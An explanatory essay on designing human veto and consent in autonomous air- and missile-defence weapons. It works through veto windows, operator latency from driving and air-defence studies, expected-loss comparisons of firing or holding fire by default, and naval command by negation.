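# Designing the human veto in weapon systems that can fire on their own

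## What approval and veto mean in a weapon system

A human veto in a weapon system is a person's power to stop the system from firing when it would otherwise fire on its own. With approval, the system prepares the shot and fires only if a person consents. Both arrangements have existed for decades, mostly in air and missile defence, where a crew may face several incoming missiles and have too little time to aim and fire at each one by hand. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences able to fire at incoming objects while a person only supervises. These defences include American Aegis warships, Patriot missile batteries, and the devices that some armoured vehicles carry to shoot down rockets.

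An engagement, the sequence from detecting an object through firing on it to the weapon's arrival, has several moments at which a person can say yes or no, though the word "approval" suggests only one. The person can do different things at each.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a hostile aircraft launches a missile at a warship from 100 nautical miles away, and the missile flies at three times the speed of sound. It will arrive in about three minutes. The crew and the ship's combat system (its radars, computers and weapons) have that long to do everything described below.

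The radar detects an echo. There is nothing to veto yet, though somebody has already influenced the outcome by choosing where the sensors search.

Software then combines successive echoes, along with reports from other ships and aircraft, into a track. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) defines a track as the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object": its position, velocity, class, type and, where possible, identity. Each track should correspond to one physical object, but the software can make mistakes when objects fly close together or manoeuvre suddenly, or when sensors disagree. The operator judges the track and never sees the object, so if the software has confused two aircraft, even a careful operator will base the veto decision on a track that matches no real object.

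The next step is identification. One tool is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The defender sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft may have broken equipment or the wrong code. The system therefore combines IFF with speed, height, course and other clues to assign a label. Patriot's labels range from "true friend" through "unknown" to "hostile". An operator who corrects a wrong label at this stage may prevent a mistaken shot before anyone has to veto it.

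The decision to fire rests on two sets of rules. Rules of engagement are orders that tell a crew when it may use force and who may authorise it. For instance, they might treat it as a sign of hostile intent when an aircraft's radar stops searching and locks on to a single ship. The other set, which engineers call "doctrine", is in the combat system's software. As Bath explains, the system compares a track's identity, characteristics and motion with that doctrine to reach an engagement decision. Consent and veto, in the usual sense, apply at this step.

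To fire, the system selects a weapon, schedules the launch, loads the missile with a common clock and coordinates, and ignites the motor. A stop order can work up to ignition if it reaches the launcher in time. After that, the crew's ability to stop the missile depends on how it finds its target. Bath describes missiles that guide themselves after launch, missiles that receive updated target data by radio, and missiles that take steering commands from the ship. A veto after launch requires both a radio link and a weapon that accepts an order to abort. Scharre and Horowitz note that some guided weapons accept such orders in flight and that nobody can recall "fire and forget" weapons.

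Finally the system assesses the result and, if the target is still flying, may shoot again. A person can refuse the second shot even after missing the chance to refuse the first. Waiting has a price, though, and Bath gives a simple formula from which one can estimate it. If $N_T$ missiles attack, the defence has $N_L$ chances to hit each of them, and each chance succeeds with probability $P_K$, then the probability of destroying the whole raid is

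$$P_{RA} = \left[1-(1-P_K)^{N_L}\right]^{N_T}.$$

If a defence has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile on each attempt, its chance of stopping all of five incoming missiles is 87 per cent with three attempts at each, 62 per cent with two and 17 per cent with one. These figures assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently, which is only approximately true of real defences. Even so, a pause for human approval that uses up one of the three attempts could make it much more likely that a missile gets through. This is the military case for letting the system fire unless someone objects. It is a good case when the targets really are missiles, but the formula does not account for the risk of shooting at the wrong thing.

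### Consent, veto and full autonomy

In consent mode the system fires only if a human approves. Military writers call this "human in the loop", and specialists in human-machine design call it "management by consent". In veto mode the system fires unless a human stops it. The corresponding terms are "human on the loop" and "management by exception". Patriot can run in either mode. Under full autonomy, or "human out of the loop", the system selects and attacks a target and nobody can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz's example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself on its target). Its crew launches it to hunt for radars without knowing which radar it will hit.

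Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer consent to exception because it obliges the operator to stay engaged. They worry about automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. An operator with this bias accepts the machine's answer and disregards evidence against it. Cowen and Williams list long uneventful watches, fatigue and boredom among the causes. They do not extend their preference for consent to situations with almost no time to respond, which include much of missile defence. For the remaining cases, they offer a design argument but no trial showing how much consent helps.

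A finer vocabulary comes from work on remotely controlled submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Engineers still use the ten-level scale that came out of that work, usually in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does | Mode at the firing step |
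|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Manual, with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Manual, with advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Manual, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Autonomous for that shot |
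| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Autonomous |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Autonomous |

Levels 5 and 6 can look identical on a screen, with the same proposed target and the same operator, but if the operator does nothing, the system holds fire at level 5 and fires at level 6. The line between levels 6 and 7 is less fixed than the table suggests, because a system can move from one to the other without anyone changing its mode. An operator in veto mode may have time to object when the target is a slow aircraft at long range. If the target is a rocket fired from nearby, the same system in the same mode may launch before the operator has taken in the warning, in which case it is working at level 7 for that shot.

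Later researchers applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Giving a whole weapon one number is tempting but suits air defence less well, because a system might label tracks with no human involvement and still ask permission to fire. Its firing step would be at level 5, but the person consenting would be relying on a label that nobody approved.

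### Which step the loop covers

The term "the loop" presents the same difficulty. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds a track on radar, determines that it is hostile and launches. The missile flies to a chosen volume of sky, switches on its own radar, detects the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but out of it if the term refers to the missile's guidance.

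DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the same ambiguity in a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop of driving, because they set the speed and hold the wheel, but on the loop of keeping a safe distance, which the car does by itself. People also disagree about the uncrewed "wingmen" that the US Air Force is developing. A pilot in another aircraft would direct them by calling plays, as in American football. One might place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

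DiNapoli has a further complaint, which is that the phrase sets no minimum for human judgement. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target before the gun fires. That sounds like consent mode. But the window is usually very short, and a former operator described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to do the rest. Someone who presses whenever a light comes on adds delay and not much else. DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should abandon the loop and ask for "meaningful human control" across a weapon's development and use. (American policy does not in fact require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out about the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.)

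This seems right as an objection to using the loop as a legal standard. It is weaker against the terms "consent mode" and "veto mode" when they refer to one named step, because the modes then differ in a factual way, which is whether the missile leaves the launcher if the operator does nothing. That fact shows who has to act, but only measurement can show whether that person can judge well in the time allowed.

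### Three different powers to stop

Someone who says that a human "can always stop it" may have any of three powers in mind.

Refusing a single shot means cancelling the engagement of one track while the defence continues against the others. This is the veto in its proper sense, and it is demanding. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that a weapon firing whenever sensor data match a target profile removes its user's discretion to hold fire, unless someone supervises it directly and has both the time and a mechanism to intervene.

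Halting all firing is cruder but easier to guarantee. Scharre and Horowitz accept that supervisors may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, but note that they can still shut the system down before it makes another. A crew on the same ship or base as the weapon can even intervene through the hardware if the software fails or an intruder has tampered with it. A halt limits how many mistakes the system makes, but it doesn't save the aircraft that the first missile hits. It also leaves everyone the system was protecting without that defence, so a crew that believes a real attack is under way has good reason to hesitate.

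Before anyone has to consider a particular shot, a commander can change the rules under which the system fires by restricting the types of target, the area or the hours of operation. Boulanin and colleagues treat such limits as a form of human control in their own right, alongside supervision and measures that keep civilians out of the area. All of these can work when an engagement is too fast for anyone to follow.

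The same person rarely holds all three powers. Work is divided even inside one Patriot unit. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid* describes a crew in which one operator's job is to warn the others that an attack is imminent. American doctrine treats identifying a target, committing a weapon and engaging as separate authorities. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a manual on short-range air defence, centralises planning, which higher headquarters keep revising through new orders, and leaves engagement decisions to individual crews. A crew that notices a bad rule may therefore have to reject the resulting engagements one at a time, or stop firing altogether, until someone else changes the rule.

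### Seconds and days

In defensive fire control, the attacker determines how much time there is for approval. Armed forces also strike targets that their staffs choose beforehand, such as a bridge or a headquarters, and approving those strikes can take from minutes to days. Somebody approving a planned strike can ask for a fresh image or a legal opinion, which no one defending a ship against a missile has time to do. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* lists the stages of the wider naval cycle as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means establishing a location.

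A cruise missile may fly for several hours, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that its controllers may have no current, detailed picture of the target just before impact. They approved the strike based on what the target was and how likely it seemed that civilians would be nearby. To keep a veto over the strike, they need a link to the weapon and someone watching the target, whereas the ship's crew needs a few more seconds and a clear display. A procedure copied from one setting to the other would address the wrong needs.

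In either setting, the designer must first make sure that the veto window is longer than the veto latency. The window runs from the moment the operator learns of an intended engagement to the last moment at which anyone can stop it. The latency is the time the operator and equipment need to notice a problem, judge it and carry out a stop. Somebody must then choose the default, which is what the system does if the operator does nothing or the link fails. The firing rules and displays have to let the operator recognise a wrong shot in time to stop it, and the stop order has to reach the launcher or the weapon. Tests have to count both the wrong engagements that operators miss and the false vetoes, which are correct engagements that operators stop. If designers build or train the software to maximise some objective, they must also check how a human stop affects the score, because a system that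 earns credit only for targets destroyed scores lower whenever its operator correctly stops an engagement.

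## Working out how long the operator has to stop an engagement

A designer finds the veto window by working backwards from the end of the engagement. The interceptor has to meet the incoming object no closer than some minimum distance from whatever the system protects. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time from the latest moment it can do so gives the latest useful launch time. Tracking, classification, display and launch preparation take up part of the time before then, and the operator has the rest to veto the launch.

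Suppose the radar first tracks an object at distance $R_0$ and the interceptor must meet it at distance $R_i$. The object flies straight in at speed $v$ and the interceptor flies out at speed $u$. The window is then

$$W = \frac{R_0-R_i}{v} - \frac{R_i}{u} - D + A,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the machine delays and $A$ is any further time during which the crew can still abort the missile in flight. For a missile that accepts no orders after launch, $A$ is zero.

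### An invented example

An object approaches at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the radar starts tracking it at 27 km. The interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and must meet the object at 6 km. The object takes 70 seconds to cover the 21 km in between. The interceptor takes about 7 seconds to fly 6 km, so it must launch within about 63 seconds of the start of tracking.

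The software takes 8 seconds to form a reliable track, 10 to classify it and 2 to display it on the operator's screen. The launcher then needs 5 seconds of preparation that nobody can interrupt. These delays total 25 seconds and leave the operator 38 seconds to stop the engagement.

| Rounded times | Object at 300 m/s | Object at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Object flies from 27 km to 6 km | 70 s | 23 s |
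| Interceptor flies out to 6 km | 7 s | 7 s |
| Time until the last useful launch | 63 s | 17 s |
| Machine delays | 25 s | 25 s |
| Veto window | 38 s | None |

Against the faster object, the system would be too late even with no human involved. If engineers cut the machine delays to 15 seconds, the system could hit the object, but the operator would have less than 2 seconds to stop the engagement. An upgrade can therefore make a weapon effective against a new class of target without giving the operator enough time to supervise it.

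The 38 seconds are also a maximum, because the operator gets that long only if the software waits until the last useful moment to launch. Leaving time for a second shot means firing earlier. If the crew needs 5 seconds between the first interception attempt and the second launch, the first missile has to leave about 15 seconds sooner, and the veto window shrinks to 23 seconds. Whoever sets the firing rules has to decide whether to use those 15 seconds to give the operator longer to veto or to allow a second shot.

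### How often a stop arrives in time

Operators do not take the same time on every occasion. Someone who is already looking at the track may stop the engagement in 6 seconds, and the same person may take 30 when busy with another screen. Veto latency is therefore better treated as a distribution than as a single number. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable first choice. The logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve, so the times themselves are never negative and have a long tail of slow responses. With median latency $m$ and spread $\sigma$, the chance that a stop arrives within the window is

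$$P(\text{in time}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(W/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If the median is 12 seconds and the spread is 0.5 (again, invented figures), about two thirds of stops take between 7 and 20 seconds.

| Veto window | Stop arrives in time | Operator stops a wrong engagement, if 70% of timely judgements are right |
|---|---|---|
| 38 s | 99% | 69% |
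| 20 s | 85% | 59% |
| 10 s | 36% | 25% |

The mean latency in this example is 13.6 seconds. If the window were exactly that long, four in ten stops would come too late. For 95 per cent to come in time, the window would have to be 27 seconds long.

To stop a wrong engagement, the operator must both judge it correctly and veto it in time, and these have separate probabilities. Allowing more than 38 seconds barely raises the chance of vetoing in time, and the operator still misses about three wrong engagements in ten unless the extra time brings better evidence or clearer thinking. At the other extreme, an operator who vetoes every engagement on sight will always be in time, but will stop all the right engagements as well as the wrong ones.

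The spread of 0.5 has some empirical support from studies of driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from an automated vehicle. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean time was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution that ratio equals $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which implies a spread of about 0.48. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. But in *ViE-Take*, a dataset on drivers' emotions during takeovers, the time to press a button followed a normal distribution, so response times don't always have this shape. The 12-second median is a guess, and a designer would have to replace it with times from real operators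 at the real console.

### What drivers and air-defence crews have needed

Taking over from an automated car resembles a veto in that a person who has been supervising, or doing something else, must suddenly act. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times covering 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers near the fast end had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

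That range probably reflects urgency as much as ability. When experimenters gave drivers more time before the car reached the limit of what it could handle, the drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to respond. Adding ten seconds to a veto window may therefore add less than ten seconds of margin. The same meta-analysis found that holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the response, and that drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Operators who have just practised and know they are being tested will probably respond faster than they would six hours into an ordinary watch.

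These times run only until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that they had studied how fast drivers took over, not how well, and that individuals could have been much slower than the averages. In the 540 takeovers analysed in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers pressed the takeover button after 3.12 seconds on average, then needed another 3.89 seconds, and 21.2 seconds in the slowest case, to regain control of the car. A driver can press the button before understanding the situation, but an operator with a veto has to understand it first, because pressing the button is the decision.

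Researchers therefore recommend budgets for drivers that are longer than the takeover times. Liang and colleagues found recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average left 6 seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Part of that surplus is for steering or braking, so the ratio doesn't transfer directly to a veto. Liang and colleagues also warn against budgets that are too long, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Policy Bytes' *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* nonetheless draws on this research in proposing a legal minimum of five seconds before many lethal engagements.

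Times from driving are best read as a lower bound for air defence, because a driver who looks up sees the road, while an air-defence operator has to find the right symbol among several. Jorgensen and Strub (1979), in *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment*, timed US Army crews doing this in 1975 in a prototype of the AN/TSQ-73 command post. Three crews, each with an officer and two enlisted men, worked through simulated raids over six nights. One operator identified tracks and another assigned missile batteries to the hostile ones, while the computer recorded every switch they pressed.

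The crews took 208 seconds on average to identify a hostile aircraft and assign a battery to it, measured from about 24 seconds after first radar contact. Correctly identifying a friendly aircraft took 57 seconds. That is closer to the time a veto requires, but it is surprisingly long for a task in which the operator didn't have to weigh any evidence. A simulated message changed the track's symbol, and the operator selected the track and pressed switches to find out whether it was friendly. The 57 seconds may include some time spent waiting for the message.

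A modern console should be faster. But if stops in the invented example took 57 seconds on average, with the same spread, only about 29 per cent would arrive within 38 seconds.

### Several tracks at once

If four objects arrive together and one operator judges them one after another, the 38-second window leaves less than 10 seconds for each. In practice the operator will spend longer on some tracks than on others. If each track gets as long as it needs, with the same 12-second median and 0.5 spread, the operator will finish the first in time in 99 per cent of cases, the second in about 86 per cent, the third in a little less than half and the fourth in about 11 per cent. In veto mode the system fires on any track the operator has not reached, so the order of the tracks on the screen partly determines which ones get any human judgement.

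Jorgensen and Strub saw crews reach this limit. The time to identify an aircraft rose by only about two seconds for each additional aircraft in the wave. The time to assign a battery was already climbing steeply at eight aircraft and peaked at 176 seconds per aircraft when sixteen attacked together. In larger waves it fell back to about 100 seconds, but crews also completed assignments for a smaller share of the hostile aircraft they had identified. That share dropped from about 70 per cent in small and medium waves to 49 per cent in waves of 25 or more, a decline that a designer who looked only at response times would have missed. Jorgensen and Strub suspected that the overloaded operators had switched to a quicker and worse way of choosing.

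A later experiment included an actual veto window. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Three of them worked in veto mode, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself but showed a countdown up to 30 seconds before each action, so that the operator could cancel the action. The other nine were split among three lower levels of automation and gave the firing orders themselves. Operators occasionally received a red message, with a sound, that a target was no longer to be attacked.

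Across all four arrangements, drones destroyed a cancelled target once in the slower sessions and seven times in the faster ones. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in a slow session and three in a fast one, so the rate rose from roughly 4 per cent to 19 per cent. According to the report's summary, veto mode produced more of these wrongful strikes, but the report's statistical test found no significant difference between the arrangements. With only three people in each, the test was very unlikely to detect one. The evidence for an effect of tempo is stronger, because every participant worked at both speeds.

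Mitchell and colleagues also found that drones waited for attention mostly because the operator had not realised they needed anything. This accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting at low tempo and 72 per cent at high tempo. Queues, in which the operator was busy with one drone while another needed help, accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent.

A lognormal curve assumes that the operator always responds eventually. If an operator never notices one wrong engagement in ten, every percentage in the earlier table falls by a tenth, and lengthening the window will not recover that loss.

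### What uses up the window

When the operator is far from the weapon, the link delays both the picture the operator sees and the stop order sent back. A 3-second delay each way reduces a 38-second window to 32 seconds. The delay can also make the operator's judgement worse, because the picture is out of date. An object moving at 300 metres per second travels 900 metres in 3 seconds. Policy Bytes cites combat research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

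An alert can come too late for the operator to stop an engagement. In road tests of two production-style driving systems, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the cars asked the driver to take over only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before leaving their lane. Drivers typically need about 2.7 seconds. Both cars would still have passed a check that only confirmed they had a warning. The equivalent test for a weapon is to measure, for every type of target, the time between the proposed engagement appearing on the operator's screen and the last moment at which a stop works.

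Evidence can also go out of date while the operator is thinking. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes simulated teams of air and ground drones in which sensor evidence about a threat expires after a set time, which limits how long a human can deliberate before authorising a response. A longer lifetime gives the human more time to decide, but increases the risk of acting after the situation has changed. The paper recommends choosing the lifetime based on the expected decision time as well as how often the sensors report.

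### What widens it

The most direct way to give the operator more time is to detect the object earlier. In the invented example, each additional kilometre of tracking range adds 3.3 seconds against the slower object but only 1.1 against the faster one. A radar on an aircraft might provide that range, because it can detect a low-flying missile before the missile rises above a ship's horizon. Letting the interceptor meet the slower object at 5 km instead of 6 would add 4.4 seconds but would leave a smaller margin if the interceptor misses.

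Designers can also shorten the latency by having the officer who chooses the battery work the console directly. In Jorgensen and Strub's test, that officer took 91.6 seconds at the console and 131.4 when standing behind the operators and telling them what to do. Alerts help too, but estimates of how much differ widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with 64.7 per cent shorter takeover times. Zhang and colleagues compared drivers with and without an alert inside the same experiments and found a gain of 0.58 seconds. The smaller figure is safer to plan with, because comparing conditions within one experiment removes many other differences.

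An early warning followed by a final one may work better than a single alert if the time between them is right. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, drivers took over faster when the warnings were 5 or 7 seconds apart than when they were 3 or 9.

Crews can probably save the most time by identifying the tracks around them before there is anything to veto. A crew that has already matched those tracks to known flights, and marked the doubtful ones, only has to recall a judgement when the system proposes to fire. *Meaningful human command* (2023) goes further, proposing that commanders authorise actions in advance for situations that will move faster than people can react. They would rehearse in simulations slow enough to give them time to think. The drawback is that they would be judging the situation they expected, which may not be the one that arises.

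Being able to abort the missile in flight adds little time in the example. The missile flies for only 7 seconds, so if an abort order takes 2 seconds to reach it and take effect, the operator gains about 5 seconds. For an interception at 20 km, the missile would fly for 22 seconds and the operator would gain about 20, provided that somebody keeps watching the track after launch.

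## Deciding whether silence means fire or hold fire

If the operator has pressed nothing when the veto window closes, the system follows its default, which is either to fire or to hold fire. Firing by default will sometimes hit a friendly aircraft that the operator was still checking, and holding fire will sometimes let a missile through before the operator has confirmed what it is.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The choice depends on how likely a failure is, how often the person and the machine would each miss one or raise a false alarm, and how serious those errors would be. They point out that the method can also compare modes of automation, and it needs little adapting to choose between consent and veto.

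### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the chance that a track is hostile, given that the system proposes to engage it. Any track that isn't hostile, including an airliner, counts as a friend. Let $C_F$ be the harm from hitting a friend and $C_H$ the harm from letting a hostile track through.

In veto mode, the system hits a friend if the operator fails to stop the engagement in time, which happens with probability $f_V$. It lets a hostile through if the operator wrongly stops the engagement, with probability $h_V$. In consent mode, the system hits a friend if the operator wrongly approves the shot ($f_C$), and a hostile gets through if the operator refuses or consents too late ($h_C$). The expected losses per proposed engagement are

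$$L_{veto} = (1-p)\,f_V\,C_F + p\,h_V\,C_H$$

$$L_{consent} = (1-p)\,f_C\,C_F + p\,h_C\,C_H.$$

Veto mode hits more friends and consent mode lets more hostiles through, so veto mode has the lower expected loss when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{f_V-f_C}{h_C-h_V}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_H}.$$

In an invented example, an operator under veto saves half the friends and wrongly stops shots at 2 per cent of the hostiles. Under consent, the operator approves shots at 20 per cent of the friends and lets 10 per cent of the hostiles through. If both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 0.30 divided by 0.08, or 3.75. Veto is then better when hostiles outnumber friends by more than 3.75 to 1 among the proposed targets, which is when $p$ is above about 0.79.

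| Hostiles among 100 proposed targets | Errors in veto mode (friends hit + hostiles let through) | Errors in consent mode (friends hit + hostiles let through) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 + 1 = 26 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 79 | 10.5 + 1.6 = 12.1 | 4.2 + 7.9 = 12.1 |
| 95 | 2.5 + 1.9 = 4.4 | 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 |

It may seem odd that veto mode loses when 70 per cent of the proposed targets are hostile. The reason is easier to see if one operator behaves identically in both modes. The invented figures then break down like this:

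| What the operator does before time runs out | Friends | Hostiles |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to stop the engagement | 50% | 2% |
| Decides to fire | 20% | 90% |
| Reaches no decision | 30% | 8% |

The default affects only the bottom row. In this example, the operator is undecided about friends nearly four times as often as about hostiles. That is plausible, because a friendly aircraft that the software mistakes for an enemy probably confuses the operator too, and confusing tracks take longer to judge. Silence is then a sign that the track may be friendly. If 70 per cent of proposed targets are hostile, only 38 per cent of those left undecided are hostile. At the break-even point, exactly half of those left undecided are hostile.

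So a designer needs to know the share of hostiles among the tracks that operators fail to decide about, which is lower than their share among all proposed targets. The difference shrinks as operators get less time to decide. With no time, they are undecided about every track, so their silence carries no information. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the break-even share of hostiles among proposed targets then falls to 0.5.

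### Unequal costs

Firing by mistake and failing to fire are rarely equally bad. Suppose a mistaken shot could hit an airliner, while a small drone that got through would wreck a truck. If hitting the airliner is 100 times worse than losing the truck, the break-even odds rise from 3.75:1 to 375:1. Veto mode would then be justified only if fewer than three in a thousand proposed engagements were mistakes.

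Failing to fire can also do more harm than firing in error. Lecture slides about Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to launch could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If failing to stop a missile is 100 times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft, veto mode is better whenever more than 3.6 per cent of the proposed targets are hostile.

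That comparison is biased against consent mode, though, because it sets a worst-case missile against an ordinary aircraft. The formula needs the average harm from each error, and using the worst case for only one of them largely determines the answer. A missile with a chemical warhead over a crowded base might kill thousands, but many missiles carry conventional explosives and many land on empty ground.

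### Whether people behave the same in both modes

The break-even point is only as accurate as the four error rates, which may change with the mode. An operator who has to say yes may still not check properly first. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, because either the instruction included incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

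The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They missed conflicts most often when the automation was carrying out the instruction badly, particularly if it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. These were descents rather than missile attacks, but the result is a reason for caution about $f_C$. A rushed operator may consent too readily instead of running out of time, and consent mode would then lose some of its protection for friends when the window is short.

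The drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues provides some evidence for veto mode. Operators in that mode earned the highest average score for completing the mission, and observers rated their grasp of the current situation higher than in the other groups. But they answered side questions about as slowly as people who did everything by hand, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to the effort of keeping up with actions the operators were not carrying out themselves. This small experiment compared veto only with manual control and advice, so it can't settle whether veto beats consent.

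The 0.79 comes from an invented case, so it should not be used in a specification. The formula is useful for finding out which measurement would change the decision.

### Using different defaults for different cases

A system can sensibly use different defaults for two tracks on the same screen, because the break-even point depends on the harm each kind of error would do and the time available.

The most obvious way to decide what silence means is by type of threat. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist. Studies Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that its automatic mode, which fires unless the operator vetoes, was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Ballistic missiles were different because engaging them was too complex and too quick for a person to direct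 each step. This suggests that silence should mean fire for missiles, with the operator able to veto, and hold fire for aircraft until the operator consents.

Under a rule of "veto for missiles, consent for aircraft", the system fires by default on anything it labels a missile, and the label may be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war, in which it shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. Under this rule, it would have fired on both unless a human vetoed it. A safer version would fire by default only when independent evidence supports the missile label, such as a second radar that detects the same object, and would require consent in all other cases.

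A track's location can help because it is evidence about $p$ that doesn't depend on the label. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. A system could require consent before firing on any track inside a corridor, where most traffic should be friendly, and keep the veto default elsewhere. This protects only pilots who can reach the corridor and stay in it, which a pilot in a damaged aircraft may not be able to do.

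Navies have long let officers do more without asking as a ship's readiness rises. Warships used to distinguish "cruising watches", "defence watches" and "action stations". According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article for the Australian Army's journal, permissions on modern destroyers also depend on the level of threat, how close the enemy is, and whether the captain is in the operations room.

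Finally, designers can divide actions by how easily the crew can undo them. In the simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, an operator who missed the countdown to arming a weapon still had a second chance to stop it before it fired. A designer could go further and treat silence as permission for reversible steps, such as pointing a radar or readying a launcher, while requiring consent for the launch. This would make consent mode faster. If it cut the share of hostiles getting through in the invented case from 10 per cent to 5, veto mode would be better only if $p$ were above 0.91.

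A crew has to remember all these rules, so somebody should write them down. *Meaningful human command* models such a document on the advance care directive, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to choose. After an accident, investigators could compare what the system did with what the commander had authorised. The chapter leaves the terms to whoever deploys the weapon. Those terms would have to include a default for when a radio link fails, which matters especially for loitering munitions.

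### Command by negation

Naval officers have treated a captain's silence as approval for decades. American and allied forces call this command by negation, and Australians usually call it command by veto. A captain authorizes a trained officer to act within defined limits. After announcing an action, the officer can assume the captain approves unless the captain changes or forbids it.

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces the practice to the period from the Second World War to the 1950s. Before radar, a captain on the bridge could see most of what mattered and usually had time to think about it. Radar and sonar brought in more information than anyone could use on the bridge, so ships gathered it in an operations room. Aircraft and guided missiles then made fights so fast that no captain could stay well enough informed around the clock. Captains began to let warfare officers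 make decisions, mostly about using weapons, but kept the right to overrule them.

This works under fairly demanding conditions. The superior has to be present, at least on a voice circuit. The article includes presence in its definition, and captains may tighten or loosen permissions when they leave the room. The superior must also know what is happening, which is why subordinates, under the American doctrine quoted in the article, are to act without delay while "always keeping" the commander informed. The superior has to be listening too, because the waiting officer can't tell from silence whether the captain agrees, is talking to somebody else, or has a failed headset. A superior who does object may be late, as with the stop order in the incident involving the American cruiser USS Gettysburg.

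The practice also depends on the subordinate's judgement. The captain and warfare officer share an understanding of tactics and mostly use responses they have planned together. An officer who notices that a situation doesn't fit the plan can stop and ask. Software can do this only if its designers foresaw that kind of misfit and programmed it to hold fire. Command by negation is therefore a weaker precedent for veto mode than the similar names suggest, because a human officer has already judged the situation before the captain has the chance to veto.

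On a ship with Aegis, the two practices can operate together. According to the article, a person on Australia's Hobart-class destroyers programs the system to fire, or to recommend firing, when a threat meets certain conditions. If it is set to fire, it does so unless somebody watching intervenes. If the warfare officer is that person, the officer's silence lets the software fire, and the captain's silence lets the officer's decision stand. Having two supervisors may not make firing decisions twice as safe, because both may be looking at the same mistaken track and each may take the other's silence as a sign that all is well.

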